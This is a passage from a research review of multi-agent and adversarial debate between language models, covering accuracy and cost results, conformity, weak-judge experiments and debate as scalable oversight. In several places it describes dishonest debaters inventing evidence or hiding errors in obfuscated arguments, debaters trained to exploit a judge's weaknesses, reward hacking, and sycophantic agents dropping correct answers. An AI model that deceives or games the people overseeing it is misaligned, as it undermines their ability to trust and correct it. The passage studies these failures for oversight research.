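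Although both methods generated about the same number of tokens, debate used 3.4 times as many in total and took 1.6 times as long. The extra tokens are input, because every revision prompt includes other agents' answers. *The Cost of Consensus* shows the same imbalance with a team of ten Qwen2.5-7B agents. In debate, the team wrote 2,428 tokens per problem and read 15,812. When the agents revised without seeing one another's answers, they wrote 2,336 and read 3,060.

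Long debate transcripts can also distort an experiment's results. A model can handle only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and reasoning models may write tens of thousands of tokens in a turn. In *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, the transcripts of five such models outgrew windows of 16,000 to 32,000 tokens. With no room left to write, the agents returned empty answers, which the software marked as wrong. In some runs with seven agents, more than 93% of the final answers were empty. In one of the paper's main comparisons, debate initially trailed the vote by 1.84 points. Repeating the affected runs with a window of 131,000 tokens reduced the gap to 0.06 points.

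That error had made debate look worse than it was, and other studies of reasoning models could easily contain the same error. A designer can avoid it by multiplying the number of agents, the number of rounds and the tokens allowed per turn, then checking that the product fits in the model's context window. Three agents writing 10,000 tokens each over three rounds produce 90,000 tokens.

### Why exchanging answers may change nothing

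Choi and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation for these results. Their model represents an agent's belief as a set of counts, one for each possible answer. For example, an agent with a count of 3 for the right answer and 2 for a wrong one, written (3, 2), gives the right answer with probability 3/5. When an agent reads another agent's answer, it adds 1 to its count for that answer.

Formally, the counts are the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, a distribution over sets of probabilities. The agent draws a set of probabilities from it and then draws an answer using those probabilities. The two draws represent the model's uncertainty about the question and the randomness in how it generates text. Averaged over both draws, the chance of each answer equals its share of the counts. Adding 1 for each observed answer is the standard Bayesian update for this distribution.

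Suppose the agent reads one answer from a peer that also starts at (3, 2). The peer is right with probability 0.6, which changes the agent's counts to (4, 2) and raises its belief in the right answer to 4/6, or about 0.67. The peer is wrong with probability 0.4, which changes the counts to (3, 3) and lowers the belief to 0.5. The expected belief afterwards is

0.6 × 4/6 + 0.4 × 3/6 = 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6

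so on average the exchange has changed nothing. Reading more answers does not help. If the counts add up to *s* and the right answer's share is *p*, then reading *n* answers adds *np* right ones on average, and the expected belief is

(sp + np) / (s + n) = p

A quantity is a martingale when its expected next value equals its current value. Belief in the right answer still changes during any one debate, and a group in which several agents happen to start with that answer may become nearly certain of it. But other groups become just as certain of wrong answers, so the average belief across debates stays the same. The proof requires an agent's belief to equal the average belief of the agents it reads, which holds when identical agents all read one another. Choi and colleagues extend the result to mixed groups by tracking a collective belief instead.

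Voting avoids this limit because it does not need any agent to improve. If five agents are each right with probability 0.6, and there are only two possible answers, the majority is right about 68% of the time. If the five first read all the answers, update their counts and answer again before voting, the majority is right about 67% of the time under the same assumptions. Each agent is as accurate as before, but all five have updated on the same answers, so they are more likely to be wrong together.

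The model leaves out the agents' reasoning. A peer's answer adds 1 to a count whether it comes with a sound proof or an obvious arithmetic error. The download example depended on that reasoning, since ChatGPT found the right answer by working through a wrong one. If agents can recognise bad reasoning, right answers should carry more weight than wrong ones, and the expected belief will rise. Suppose the agent at (3, 2) ignores wrong answers completely. With probability 0.6 its belief goes up to 4/6, and with probability 0.4 it stays at 0.6, so the expected belief rises from 0.6 to 0.4 + 0.24 = 0.64.

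Choi and colleagues first tested this kind of bias with an answer key. Once an agent gave the right answer, the wrapper kept that answer for the rest of the debate. As in the early Reflexion experiments, the key reduced the damage rate to zero. With Qwen, average accuracy rose as high as 83.6%, well above the vote. They then replaced the key with the majority's answer. In one version, an agent that agreed with the majority kept its answer. In another, an agent adopted the majority's answer 30% of the time. Both scored about 76.3% after two rounds, better than ordinary debate but slightly below the plain vote.

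Measurements of real agents fit the theory only roughly. In Choi and colleagues' experiments, the average accuracy of the five agents barely changed from round to round. In *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, agents changed wrong answers to right ones in 7.6% of cases and right answers to wrong ones in 4.0%, so the exchange improved their individual accuracy. Agents could improve this way without judging arguments well. If they tend to switch to the most common answer, and that answer is usually right, their individual accuracy will rise towards that of the vote without passing it.

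### Following the majority

*The Cost of Consensus* directly examined how agents use what they read. Teams of ten agents answered, revised twice and voted. In debate, each agent saw the answers and shortened reasoning of the other nine. In isolated self-correction, each agent saw only its own earlier answer. A third group read reasoning about unrelated problems, to test whether any extra text would have the same effect. GSM-Hard is a version of GSM8K with large and unusual numbers, and MMLU-Hard is a selection of difficult MMLU subjects, such as college physics and formal logic. The figures are percentages.

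| Model and benchmark | One agent, one answer | Debate | Revising alone | Reading unrelated work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM-Hard | 25.6 | 58.8 | 61.0 | 63.2 |
| Ministral-3-8B, GSM-Hard | 24.7 | 20.7 | 48.3 | 31.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM-Hard | 19.7 | 39.3 | 41.0 | 40.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MMLU-Hard | 57.3 | 60.7 | 66.7 | 65.0 |
| Ministral-3-8B, MMLU-Hard | 53.7 | 62.0 | 65.3 | 65.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU-Hard | 46.0 | 45.0 | 47.7 | 43.7 |

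Revising alone beat debate in all six comparisons, though the differences for Llama were too small to be reliable. Revising alone also used less than half as many tokens as debate.

The large gains from revising alone may not contradict the research on self-correction, because the second and third attempts probably helped mainly by giving the models more space to calculate. The first answers were unusually constrained, as the GSM-Hard prompt asked for no more than four lines of reasoning. In the first round, at least one of the ten Qwen agents was right on only 39.7% of those problems. After the agents had revised alone twice, the share was 70.3%. A single Qwen agent with more room and an instruction to check its work scored 43.5%, up from 25.6%. The comparison between debate and revising alone is still fair, because both had the same number of attempts.

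Qwen did better on GSM-Hard after reading solutions to unrelated problems than after reading solutions to the problem it was asked to solve, which is harder to explain. The unrelated text was coherent mathematics, so it may have contained useful patterns of calculation. The relevant answers gave the agents no measurable advantage over irrelevant ones.

Agents mostly adopted the most common answer from the previous round. On MMLU-Hard, Qwen agents did so 85.5% of the time, and 77.2% of the time even when they saw only two other agents. The prompt had told them to evaluate the others' reasoning carefully and warned that it might be wrong.

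This conformity removed right answers from the group. When the Qwen agents revised alone, at least one of them ended with the right answer on 87.7% of the MMLU-Hard questions, compared with 74.3% after debate. But the agents agreed more after debate, with an average of 90.1% giving the same answer, compared with 81.7% after revising alone. A wrapper that stops when its agents agree would therefore treat these debates as more trustworthy, although they were right less often. Stated confidence was no more reliable. It averaged 95.1% after debate, when 59.9% of the Qwen agents' answers were right.

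Ministral failed differently on GSM-Hard. It rarely copied the majority, but after reading the other agents' answers it abandoned 70.0% of its right answers and corrected only 10.7% of its wrong ones. The long prompt appears to have disrupted its reasoning, regardless of what the other agents had said. On MMLU-Hard, an early test with Ministral exaggerated the harm from debate because a limit of 350 tokens per answer cut off 82.2% of its final replies before they reached an answer. In that test, debate scored 26.3 points below revising alone. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, it scored 3.3 points below.

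When agents do correct one another, they do it early. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* varied the number of rounds for ten mixed teams. Average accuracy rose from 84.6% with a single round of answers to 87.2% once the agents had read one another's work, then stayed flat through the fifth round. An agent reads answers that are independent of its own only in the first exchange, because its earlier answer has already influenced the ones it reads after that.

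### Different models and different personas

Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so a debate between different models might work better. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* tested this with 80 teams of three different models. Debate averaged 88.4% accuracy, and a vote over nine independent answers from the same three models averaged 89.4%. Before rounding, the gap was 1.04 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.52 to 1.61. On a second set of questions, debate trailed by 0.93 points.

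When most of a team started with a wrong answer, debate overturned it more often in mixed teams (63.7% of the time) than in teams of identical models (42.9%). Voting still did better than debate. A team that readily abandons a wrong majority answer may also abandon a right one, and the majority is right more often than wrong.

Mixing different models helped even without debate. On questions that test knowledge, some teams of weak or middling models beat their best member by at least 10 points. In those cases debate gained 13.5 points on average, but a vote by the same models gained 16.4. For a designer with several small models, the results favour taking a vote. The strength of the members mattered more than their variety. Teams of three strong models averaged 93.7%, and teams of three weak ones averaged 75.6%.

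In larger teams, with five agents drawn from four models, debate matched a vote over fifteen answers. It beat the vote by 2.8 points on MMLU when the weakest model filled two of the five places. This was the only mixed-team setting in which debate reliably beat the vote, and with so many comparisons, one such result could be luck.

Personas are an easier way to make agents differ, because a designer only has to change the prompt. Du and colleagues told their agents to act as a professor, a doctor and a mathematician, and MMLU accuracy rose from 71.1% to 74.2%. That is about three more correct answers on 100 questions, too few to rule out chance.

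The personas in *Beyond Symmetric Agents* usually lowered accuracy. The authors wrote 50 deliberately unusual characters, including a Zen master who speaks in riddles, and measured how much each model's internal representations of them differed. They used these measurements to form teams of three, ranging from the most alike to the most varied. Teams of nearly identical personas did worst, scoring 4.3 points lower on GSM8K, 4.2 on MMLU and 7.3 on CommonSenseQA than debate without personas. The most varied teams lost less, which suggests that variety was not the problem.

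The authors suggest that playing any character uses up some of a small model's capacity. Similar characters also push the agents towards similar mistakes, which a vote can't remove. Stronger models lost less accuracy, which fits this explanation. But the experiment used only the eccentric personas, so it does not show that ordinary professional roles are harmful. Choi and colleagues gave agents roles suited to the task, such as doctor and psychologist for questions about medicine. On those questions, the best debate scored 84.2% and the vote 82.4%. On GSM8K, with roles such as mathematician and programmer, the vote scored 93.7% and debate 89.0%.

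### Choosing what agents read and when they debate

If agents follow the majority, a wrapper could show them fewer copies of the majority answer. *Hear Both Sides* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) adds a filter before each new round. A model reads all the answers and picks those that disagree most with one another and with the current majority. The wrapper passes these to the agents unchanged, along with the current majority answer and how uncertain the model was when it wrote each response.

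Suppose two agents answer A and one answers B. The filter hides the other A from each agent that chose A, so that agent sees only B, which gives it a reason to reconsider. The agent that chose B sees both A answers, because hiding them would leave it with nothing new.

The case for dropping repeated answers rests on a formula for averaging estimates that tend to be wrong together. If *N* estimates are equally reliable and each pair has a correlation of ρ, their average is only as reliable as the average of

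N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With five agents and a correlation of 0.5, this comes to 5/3, or about 1.7. With 100 agents it is still just under 2. Extra agents add little if they mostly repeat one another, though each repetition takes up space in the prompt.

These are the average scores over six benchmarks, in per cent:

| Model | One answer | Majority vote | Ordinary debate | Filtered debate |
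|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 41.0 | 49.9 | 52.9 | 55.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 49.4 | 61.4 | 54.3 | 64.0 |
| Falcon3-7B | 58.3 | 73.3 | 72.2 | 74.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63.1 | 68.5 | 68.9 | 71.1 |

Filtered debate had the highest average for all four models, beating the vote by 1.1 to 6.0 points. Even ordinary debate beat the vote for two of them. This is some of the better evidence for debate, and it is consistent with the argument by Choi and colleagues that the exchange has to treat some answers differently from others. However, the filter needs an extra call before each new round, so an equal-budget comparison would have to give the vote those extra calls too.

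Debate has also improved results on a task with pictures. In *MADIAVE*, Huang and Caragea (2025) had pairs of agents infer facts missing from product descriptions, such as the neckline of a dress or the shape of a pendant. Each agent saw the photograph and the product's title, chose from a list of options and explained whether its evidence came from the picture or the text. The test set had 1,610 items, and the agents included GPT-4o, OpenAI's reasoning model o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Every model did better in debate than when it answered once. The gains came in the first one or two rounds, and GPT-4o improved by 0.2 to 3 points depending on the type of product. After that, scores levelled off or fell, and agents often agreed on a wrong answer, possibly because an agent trusted the other's advice over its own first judgement. Debate may suit photographs because one agent can point out a detail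 that the other missed, and the other can look again.

A wrapper can also reserve debate for the questions where it might help. Hu, Shen and Lakshmipathi (2026), in *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases*, compared a single answer, a vote over three answers and a debate between two agents with a moderator. Each method had a limit of 960 generated tokens per question. The main test was MuSiQue, whose questions require facts from several passages. Llama-3.1-8B scored 40.3% with the vote and 43.7% with debate, while Ministral-3-8B scored 49.0% with the vote and 47.0% with debate. Debate used far more of its token limit, so even Llama's gain may have come from the extra tokens.

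On GSM8K, Llama scored 83.3% with the vote and 60.7% with debate. The debate split its token allowance across seven calls of 64 to 192 tokens each, which left little room to work through a problem.

Debate and the vote often succeeded on different questions. With Llama on MuSiQue, debate correctly answered 47 questions that the vote got wrong, and missed 37 that the vote got right. A router that always picked the better method for each question could reach 56.0%, but part of that gain is luck. Even two separate votes would disagree on some questions, so picking the correct answer afterwards would make the pair look better than either vote alone.

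The best practical rule was to take three answers, keep the majority's choice if at least two agreed, and start a debate only if all three differed. With this rule, Llama scored 45.0%, up from 43.7% with debate on every question, and Ministral scored 50.7%, up from 49.0% with the vote. The rule sent 25% of Llama's questions and 31% of Ministral's to debate. Neither gain was statistically reliable. More elaborate routers, trained on features such as question length, did no better.

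To the extent that the rule works, it is because debate has few correct answers to spoil when all three answers differ. With Llama, the vote was right on only 16% of those questions, and debate corrected 16 answers and spoiled 2. When all three answers agreed, debate corrected 17 and spoiled 18. Debate is therefore safe where the answers differ, but many of the mistakes it can fix are ones on which every sample agrees. Hu and colleagues write that 66% of the useful debates followed a unanimous wrong vote, but by their own counts only 17 of the 47 did. The 66% figure fits only if it also includes two-to-one votes.

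To find these hidden mistakes, they asked Llama to criticise its unanimous answers and say whether it would change them. It changed all 127, though over half had been right, so its response couldn't be used to tell which questions needed a debate. They had prompted it to give a reason each answer might be wrong, which may have made it more likely to change them.

### Larger models

Most of this evidence comes from models with fewer than 35 billion parameters, and none of the studies tested a leading 2026 model. Small models are cheap to run thousands of times, and they still make enough mistakes on standard benchmarks for a method's effect to be visible. A frontier model already solves nearly every GSM8K problem, so neither debate nor a vote could improve its score much.

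Tests on somewhat larger models mostly agree with the rest. With Qwen2.5-32B, Choi and colleagues found that the vote and the best debate scored within half a point of each other on both benchmarks they tried. *The Cost of Consensus* also tested this model on GSM-Hard, where debate scored 58.6% and revising alone scored 63.0%. The model followed the majority 95.4% of the time, compared with 73.4% for the 7-billion-parameter version. It never abandoned a right answer in the final round, but by then nearly all the agents agreed, so there was little left to correct.

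However, Llama-4-Scout, the largest model in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, did better in debates with varied personas than in a vote, scoring 87% against 83% on MMLU and 91% against 89% on CommonSenseQA. The paper treats this result as anecdotal because it comes from one model and 100 questions per benchmark.

Stronger models could change the outcome if they are better at telling a sound argument from a weak one. The martingale result assumes that models can't do this, and even a modest ability would make debate raise accuracy on average. Debate might then help most on long problems where a mistake is hard to find by counting final answers but easy to see once someone points it out. GSM8K and multiple-choice questions are poor tests of this because their answers are short and easy to count.

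The findings about how much computation debate needs are more likely to hold for more capable models than the accuracy results are. The agents would still have to read one another's work, and reasoning models produce much more of it.

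## Two opposed debaters and a judge

In an adversarial pair, the wrapper assigns each debater an answer to defend throughout, whereas agents in multi-agent debate can change theirs. The debaters only have to persuade the judge, so the method works if hearing both sides helps the judge recognise the truth.

### Debate as a way to train honest models

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way to train AI systems on questions too hard for people to judge directly. Two agents each state an answer, then take turns making short statements. A person decides which agent gave the most true and useful information. One agent's win is the other's loss, so each gains by exposing the other's errors.

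The central claim is that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If so, an agent trained to win should learn to tell the truth, because a capable opponent would expose its lies. Irving and colleagues treat this as an empirical claim that may be true in some settings and false in others.

In their example, Alice and Bob debate where someone should go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska, and Bob suggests Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The traveller doesn't have to compare every destination, because the debaters follow only the line of argument they expect to be decisive.

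A judge with little time can settle much larger questions this way. Suppose Alice claims that there are 78,500 primes below one million, when there are really 78,498. She has to say how many are in each half of the range. The two counts must add up to 78,500, so at least one is wrong, and Bob picks out a wrong one. Alice then splits that half in the same way, and after about 20 rounds they disagree about a single number. The judge only has to do some addition and check whether that number is prime.

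In a debate with two statements, Alice wins on question *q* if she can make a statement *x* that the judge *H* accepts whatever reply *y* Bob gives:

∃x ∀y H(q, x, y)

Each further turn adds another "there is" (∃) or "for all" (∀). Irving and colleagues show that with perfect play and a polynomial number of turns, a polynomial-time judge can decide any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and no time limit. A judge that checks one agent's answer without an opponent can decide only questions in NP, which is probably a much smaller class.

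The judge's work is easy in the prime example, but Bob has to know which half contains the error. In the original scheme, an honest debater might need exponentially many steps to find out. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) designed versions in which the honest debater needs only polynomially many steps, even if the dishonest debater uses exponentially many.

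In Irving's original proposal, agents would learn by debating each other many times and could then answer questions without a debate. A wrapper instead runs a new debate for every question, usually between models that have had no such training. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) points out that the theory guarantees accurate verdicts only once training has converged. Experiments are therefore needed to find out whether prompting alone produces accurate verdicts.

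### How a wrapper runs a debate

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had ordinary chat models debate questions from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension test. The questions were about science-fiction stories of roughly 7,000 tokens, which the debaters could read but the judge could not. Each question had two possible answers, the correct one and the most tempting wrong one.

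```
transcript = []
for round in 1 .. 3:
    a = call(DEBATER_PROMPT, story, question, answer_A, transcript)
    b = call(DEBATER_PROMPT, story, question, answer_B, transcript)
    transcript += label_quotes(a, b, story)
verdict_1 = call(JUDGE_PROMPT, question, transcript)
verdict_2 = call(JUDGE_PROMPT, question, swap_sides(transcript))
```

The debaters write at the same time in each round, so neither can reply to the other's latest argument. The prompt asks them for an opening case, then a critique of the opponent, then a rebuttal. Without this guidance, they often repeated themselves. Both debaters get the same instructions apart from their names and assigned answers, so neither is told which answer is wrong. A wrapper in real use would not have this information, and telling a model that it is defending the wrong answer makes it more likely to concede.

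Since the judge can't see the story, a debater could win by inventing evidence. To prevent this, debaters mark their quotations, and ordinary software searches the story for the same words, ignoring punctuation and capitals. It then labels each quotation as verified or unverified. With the first judge prompts, the judge accepted unverified quotations as readily as verified ones. It discounted them only when the prompt explained the labels and stressed their importance.

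Two other features of the wrapper compensate for the judge's biases. Model judges preferred longer arguments even when they were worse, so the wrapper limits each debater to 150 words per turn. The judges also favoured answers in certain positions, so the wrapper has the judge give a second verdict with the sides swapped.

### A judge who has not read the story

Khan and colleagues compared debate with two alternatives. In one, the judge works alone. In the other, called consultancy, a single adviser argues for one answer while the judge asks questions. The adviser defends the wrong answer half the time, and the judge doesn't know when. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that someone deciding whether to accept a chatbot's answer is in much the same position as the judge in consultancy.

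| Help for the judge | Model judge (GPT-4-Turbo) | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |

Guessing between two answers would score 50%, so the model judge gained very little from the consultant. Debate helped both human and model judges much more. Human judges also had a good sense of when they were right. They were at least 75% confident on 65% of the questions, and 94% of those verdicts were correct. Model judges tended to be overconfident.

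To make the experts more persuasive, the wrapper generated several versions of each argument and kept the one that another model call rated most convincing. This made judges more accurate in debate but less accurate in consultancy. In debate, the extra persuasiveness helped the side with the correct answer more than the side with the wrong one. A persuasive consultant with the wrong answer has no opponent to correct it.

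In the main experiments, each argument was chosen from 16 drafts. Three rounds with two debaters therefore needed 96 drafts and 96 ratings. With the judge's two verdicts, that made nearly 200 model calls per question. Consultancy used about half as many.

A model judge with access to the story scored 92.5%, compared with 76% from debate. If the judge can read the source, a wrapper should provide it. Debate is more useful when the source is too long for the judge, or when the judge is a person with little time.

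### When the judge can see everything

Kenton and colleagues tested debate on nine tasks, including mathematics, logic, science and questions about images. In three of them, the debaters had an article that the judge could not see. Both debaters were Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the judge was one of four models of different strengths. The table compares each judge's results after a debate with its results when it answered alone, without the article.

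| Judge | Hidden article | Text tasks with nothing hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Slightly better |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Better | No clear difference |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Better | Worse |

Gemma was probably too weak to follow the arguments. Gemini 1.5 Pro was as capable as the debaters and had the same information, so it had little to learn from them. The two judges of intermediate ability are the best test of whether debate helps a weaker model supervise a stronger one, and they gained little or nothing when the debaters had no private information. Debate also made no clear difference on the image questions.

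Debate beat consultancy on every type of task, but consultancy is a weak baseline because the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time. Kenton and colleagues therefore also examined cases where the consultant defended the answer it would have chosen itself. Judges accepted its wrong answers about as readily as its right ones. When one debater defended its own choice and another opposed it, judges rejected many more wrong answers, but also more right ones.

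As with repair and damage, the second effect can easily cancel the first, because the debater's own choice was right 84% of the time on the text tasks where nothing was hidden. Overall accuracy on those tasks was about the same as in consultancy for the strongest judge and lower for weaker judges. Debate may still be worthwhile if accepting a wrong answer is much worse than rejecting a right one.

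Khan and colleagues had seen the same pattern in earlier attempts. When GPT-4 judged debates between copies of itself on ten benchmarks, debate beat ordinary prompting on only one. A weaker judge, Claude 2, gained nothing from hearing GPT-4 debaters on MMLU. When the debaters have no information that the judge lacks, the judge can rely on its own knowledge and ignore the debate. Debaters also struggled to argue persuasively for false answers on such questions, and often gave up.

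Early experiments with human debaters on QuALITY found no significant benefit from debate, but *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) did. How much the judges could see also helps explain this difference. According to *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), the early judges could read the story for a short time, while the later ones could not read it at all. The later debates were also longer, and judges could ask questions.

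### Tests with 2025 and 2026 models

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, found clear gains with no information hidden from the judge. Their setup resembles an ordinary proposer and critic wrapper. A stronger model proposes an answer, and a critic running on the same model agrees or disagrees with it. Both then argue their case, and a weaker model judges whether the answer is right. In the baseline, the proposer defends its answer without a critic.

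The tasks were programming problems and ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual logic puzzles. The score is macro-F1, which averages how well the judge identifies right answers and how well it identifies wrong ones, so a judge can't score well by approving everything. The last two columns show how often judges that gave correct verdicts had worked through the problem themselves.

| Debater and judge | Task | Change in score with a critic, points | Judge checked, no critic | Judge checked, with critic |
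|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

The critic helped in the first three pairings, where it could tell right answers from wrong ones better than the judge alone. In the last two, the critic was no better at this than the judge. Those judges also checked less when a critic was present, and tended to summarise its objection instead of testing it. With only five pairings, it is hard to separate the effects of the critic's advantage and the judge's checking from the general strength of the models. The Qwen3.5-122B gain fell to 7.3 points with a simpler judge prompt.

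Most of the improvement came from judges rejecting more wrong answers. In the three successful pairings, judges' approval rate for wrong answers fell by 7.3 to 10.0 points, while their rejection rate for right answers barely changed. On the programming problems, Elasky and colleagues also tried replacing the critic with a second independent proposer, to keep the amount of computation similar, but this didn't close the gap. They haven't yet run that comparison on the puzzles.

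The later rounds of argument had no measurable benefit, since judges who saw only the answer and the critic's first response did as well as those who saw the full debate. Kenton and colleagues had also found no significant difference between one round and three, and in Khan's tests model judges did best after one or two rounds. For a wrapper, one critique followed by a verdict is probably enough.

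Some of these wrappers might not need the judge either. In the successful pairings, the judge scored within three points of the critic, so the wrapper could have accepted the critic's verdict directly. The weaker judge adds little when the only aim is a more accurate answer, but it matters when the designer doesn't trust the stronger model, which is the situation Irving and colleagues had in mind.

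People may gain more from debate than current model judges do. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate little-known scientific and technical developments. They balanced the groups so that about half the judges began with a false belief about the topic. Human accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after debate, while with a consultant it went from 51.3% to 48.8%. Debate corrected some misconceptions but left accuracy not far above guessing.

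Many of the model judges already knew the answers, whereas the people, like Khan's judges, were hearing facts they mostly didn't know. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though the fall was not statistically significant. Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The stronger models started with more right answers, so they had less to learn from a debate and more answers that it could change for the worse.

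*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) also found that debate helped people judge claims about COVID-19. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after consultancy.

Training the debaters could change these results. Carro and colleagues describe one 2026 study in which training with a weaker judge improved accuracy on mathematics, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses. In another study, debate training reduced reward hacking, where a model earns a high score without doing the task properly.

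### Arguments too large to check

A dishonest debater may make a false case that its opponent cannot refute. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described this problem, known as obfuscated arguments, in 2020, after experiments in which people debated physics questions. The dishonest side could build a long, complicated argument containing a mistake, and the honest side might know that the conclusion was wrong but be unable to find the mistake.

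For example, fast tests can show that a large number is not prime without revealing its factors. Suppose Bob has run such a test on the product of two huge primes, and Alice claims that this number is prime. She divides the possible factors, up to the number's square root, into 1,000 ranges and says that none of them contains a factor. Exactly one of her 1,000 statements is false, but neither debater has a practical way to find it. If Bob can challenge only one statement, he will almost certainly choose a true one and lose.

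In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras still have Alice break the problem into smaller claims, but Bob now estimates the probability that each is true. If there is one hidden error among 1,000 claims, he can give each a probability of 99.9%. Alice then has to show that one of his estimates is wrong, but she can hardly improve on them because she can't find the false claim either. Bob's estimates are computationally indistinguishable from the truth, which means that no feasible calculation can tell the two apart. If Alice hides an error again in the next round, his estimate is off by at most one in a million.

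The guarantee assumes that Alice has no large advantage over Bob in computing power, and that the argument is stable, meaning that small errors in the probabilities of its steps don't change the conclusion much. Many sound arguments may not be stable. If a proof has 1,000 independent steps, each with a 99.9% probability of being true, the chance that all of them are true is only about 37%. An honest debater might therefore need a more stable argument for the same conclusion. The guarantee also applies only to debaters that play well, so it doesn't cover a wrapper that merely prompts two models.

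This problem is probably rare in short debates, because 150 words per turn leave little room for a thousand-step argument. It matters more when a model defends a long technical plan or a large program that the judge can't check in full.

### Telling a role to be hostile

A designer can make debaters more combative just by changing their prompts. *Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate* (2023) tried this to address a weakness of self-criticism. Once a model is confident in an answer, further reflection may produce no new ideas, even if the answer is wrong. Its wrapper had agents argue "tit for tat" while a judge managed the debate and produced a final answer.

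According to a survey, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-3.5 with this method could outperform GPT-4 without it on a difficult benchmark. That result doesn't show how much of the gain came from opposition and how much from the extra calls. The method worked well only with a modest level of opposition and a flexible stopping point. One likely reason is that a debater that has to dispute everything will also dispute correct claims. The judge could also be unfair when the debaters ran on different models.

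*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) also favours limited opposition. It proves that letting two advisers collaborate gives higher accuracy than assigning them opposite sides when the judge is weak and both advisers are reasonably well calibrated. Assigned sides make the advisers disagree on every question, so the judge must always choose between them, and a judge with no relevant ability does no better than a coin toss. If the advisers are free to agree, the judge may not have to choose. In practice, the calibration condition may fail because an adviser may be confidently wrong. Elasky's critic is a compromise, because it looks for faults but may agree with the answer.

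In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, Qian (2026) measured the effect of tone. Groups of two or three models discussed 50 opinion questions from international surveys. For each reply, the wrapper gave the model a friendly, neutral or hostile instruction. The friendly instruction was to seek common ground, and the hostile one was to test each position and avoid agreeing without a substantive reason. The models also reported how much they agreed with the previous speaker and which survey option they now preferred.

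| Instruction | Replies reporting strong agreement |
|---|---|
| Friendly | 70.7–96.3% |
| Neutral | 64.7–92.4% |
| Hostile | 9.5–19.3% |

The ranges cover six combinations of models and group sizes. Hostile instructions greatly reduced strong agreement but rarely produced strong disagreement, which was reported in only 9 of 7,797 replies. In pairs running on the same model, most replies to hostile instructions still leaned towards agreement, and 12.0% leaned towards disagreement, compared with 43.7% in pairs from different model families. A separate model that read the replies without seeing the instructions or the self-reports mostly confirmed these ratings.

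However, the models' last recorded option matched their first in 92.2% to 96.6% of comparisons. The high agreement under neutral instructions suggests that the models often held similar views from the start, so in many cases there may have been little to change. Some did soften their reasoning. After an objection, Qwen3.8-27B usually moved from complete to partial agreement with its earlier statement but kept the same option.

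The experiment shows that the amount of disagreement in a transcript depends heavily on the prompt. A wrapper that continues until its critic stops objecting may therefore stop based more on the critic's instructions than on faults in the draft. The experiment can't show whether hostile critics find more errors, because opinion questions have no correct answers and Qian did not measure answer quality.

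### Agreeing too easily

Models can also agree when they should not, which *Peacemaker or Troublemaker* (2025) calls sycophancy. In its description, a sycophantic debater gives up a correct answer to agree with an incorrect one, while a sycophantic judge repeats a polished or confident argument despite its serious errors. Khan's judges were sycophantic in this way when they trusted quotations that the software had marked as unverified.

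Assigning sides doesn't fully prevent debaters from conceding. Khan and colleagues found that debaters given the wrong answer often conceded, probably because they had been trained to be honest. The researchers chose QuALITY partly because a long story usually contains some evidence for either side, which makes concessions rarer. Frequent concessions make debate look more effective than it is, because the judge can score well by picking whichever side didn't concede. This doesn't work when the debaters don't know which answer is wrong.

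If several judges discuss a case, they can also be sycophantic toward one another. Carro and colleagues gave some model judges a true belief about the topic and others a false one, then had them deliberate after the debate. In panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority who held the true belief abandoned the correct answer 16.5% of the time, while those who held the false belief adopted the correct answer 8.6% of the time. In panels of different models, the figures were 11.1% and 27.8%, so judges in the minority were more likely to adopt the correct answer than to abandon it.

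Requiring three identical judges to agree lowered their accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. Among people, a vote weighted by confidence was right 45.8% of the time before the debate and 65.3% after it. The groups that then discussed the case did no better after the discussion.

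## Critics trained to find faults: CriticGPT and its successors

The critics in the earlier sections were general-purpose models prompted to look for faults. Developers can also train a model to criticise, which requires a way to tell good criticism from bad. The first trained critics learned from people's comments and ratings. Later ones learned from an outside check, or from how well the proposer did after receiving the criticism.

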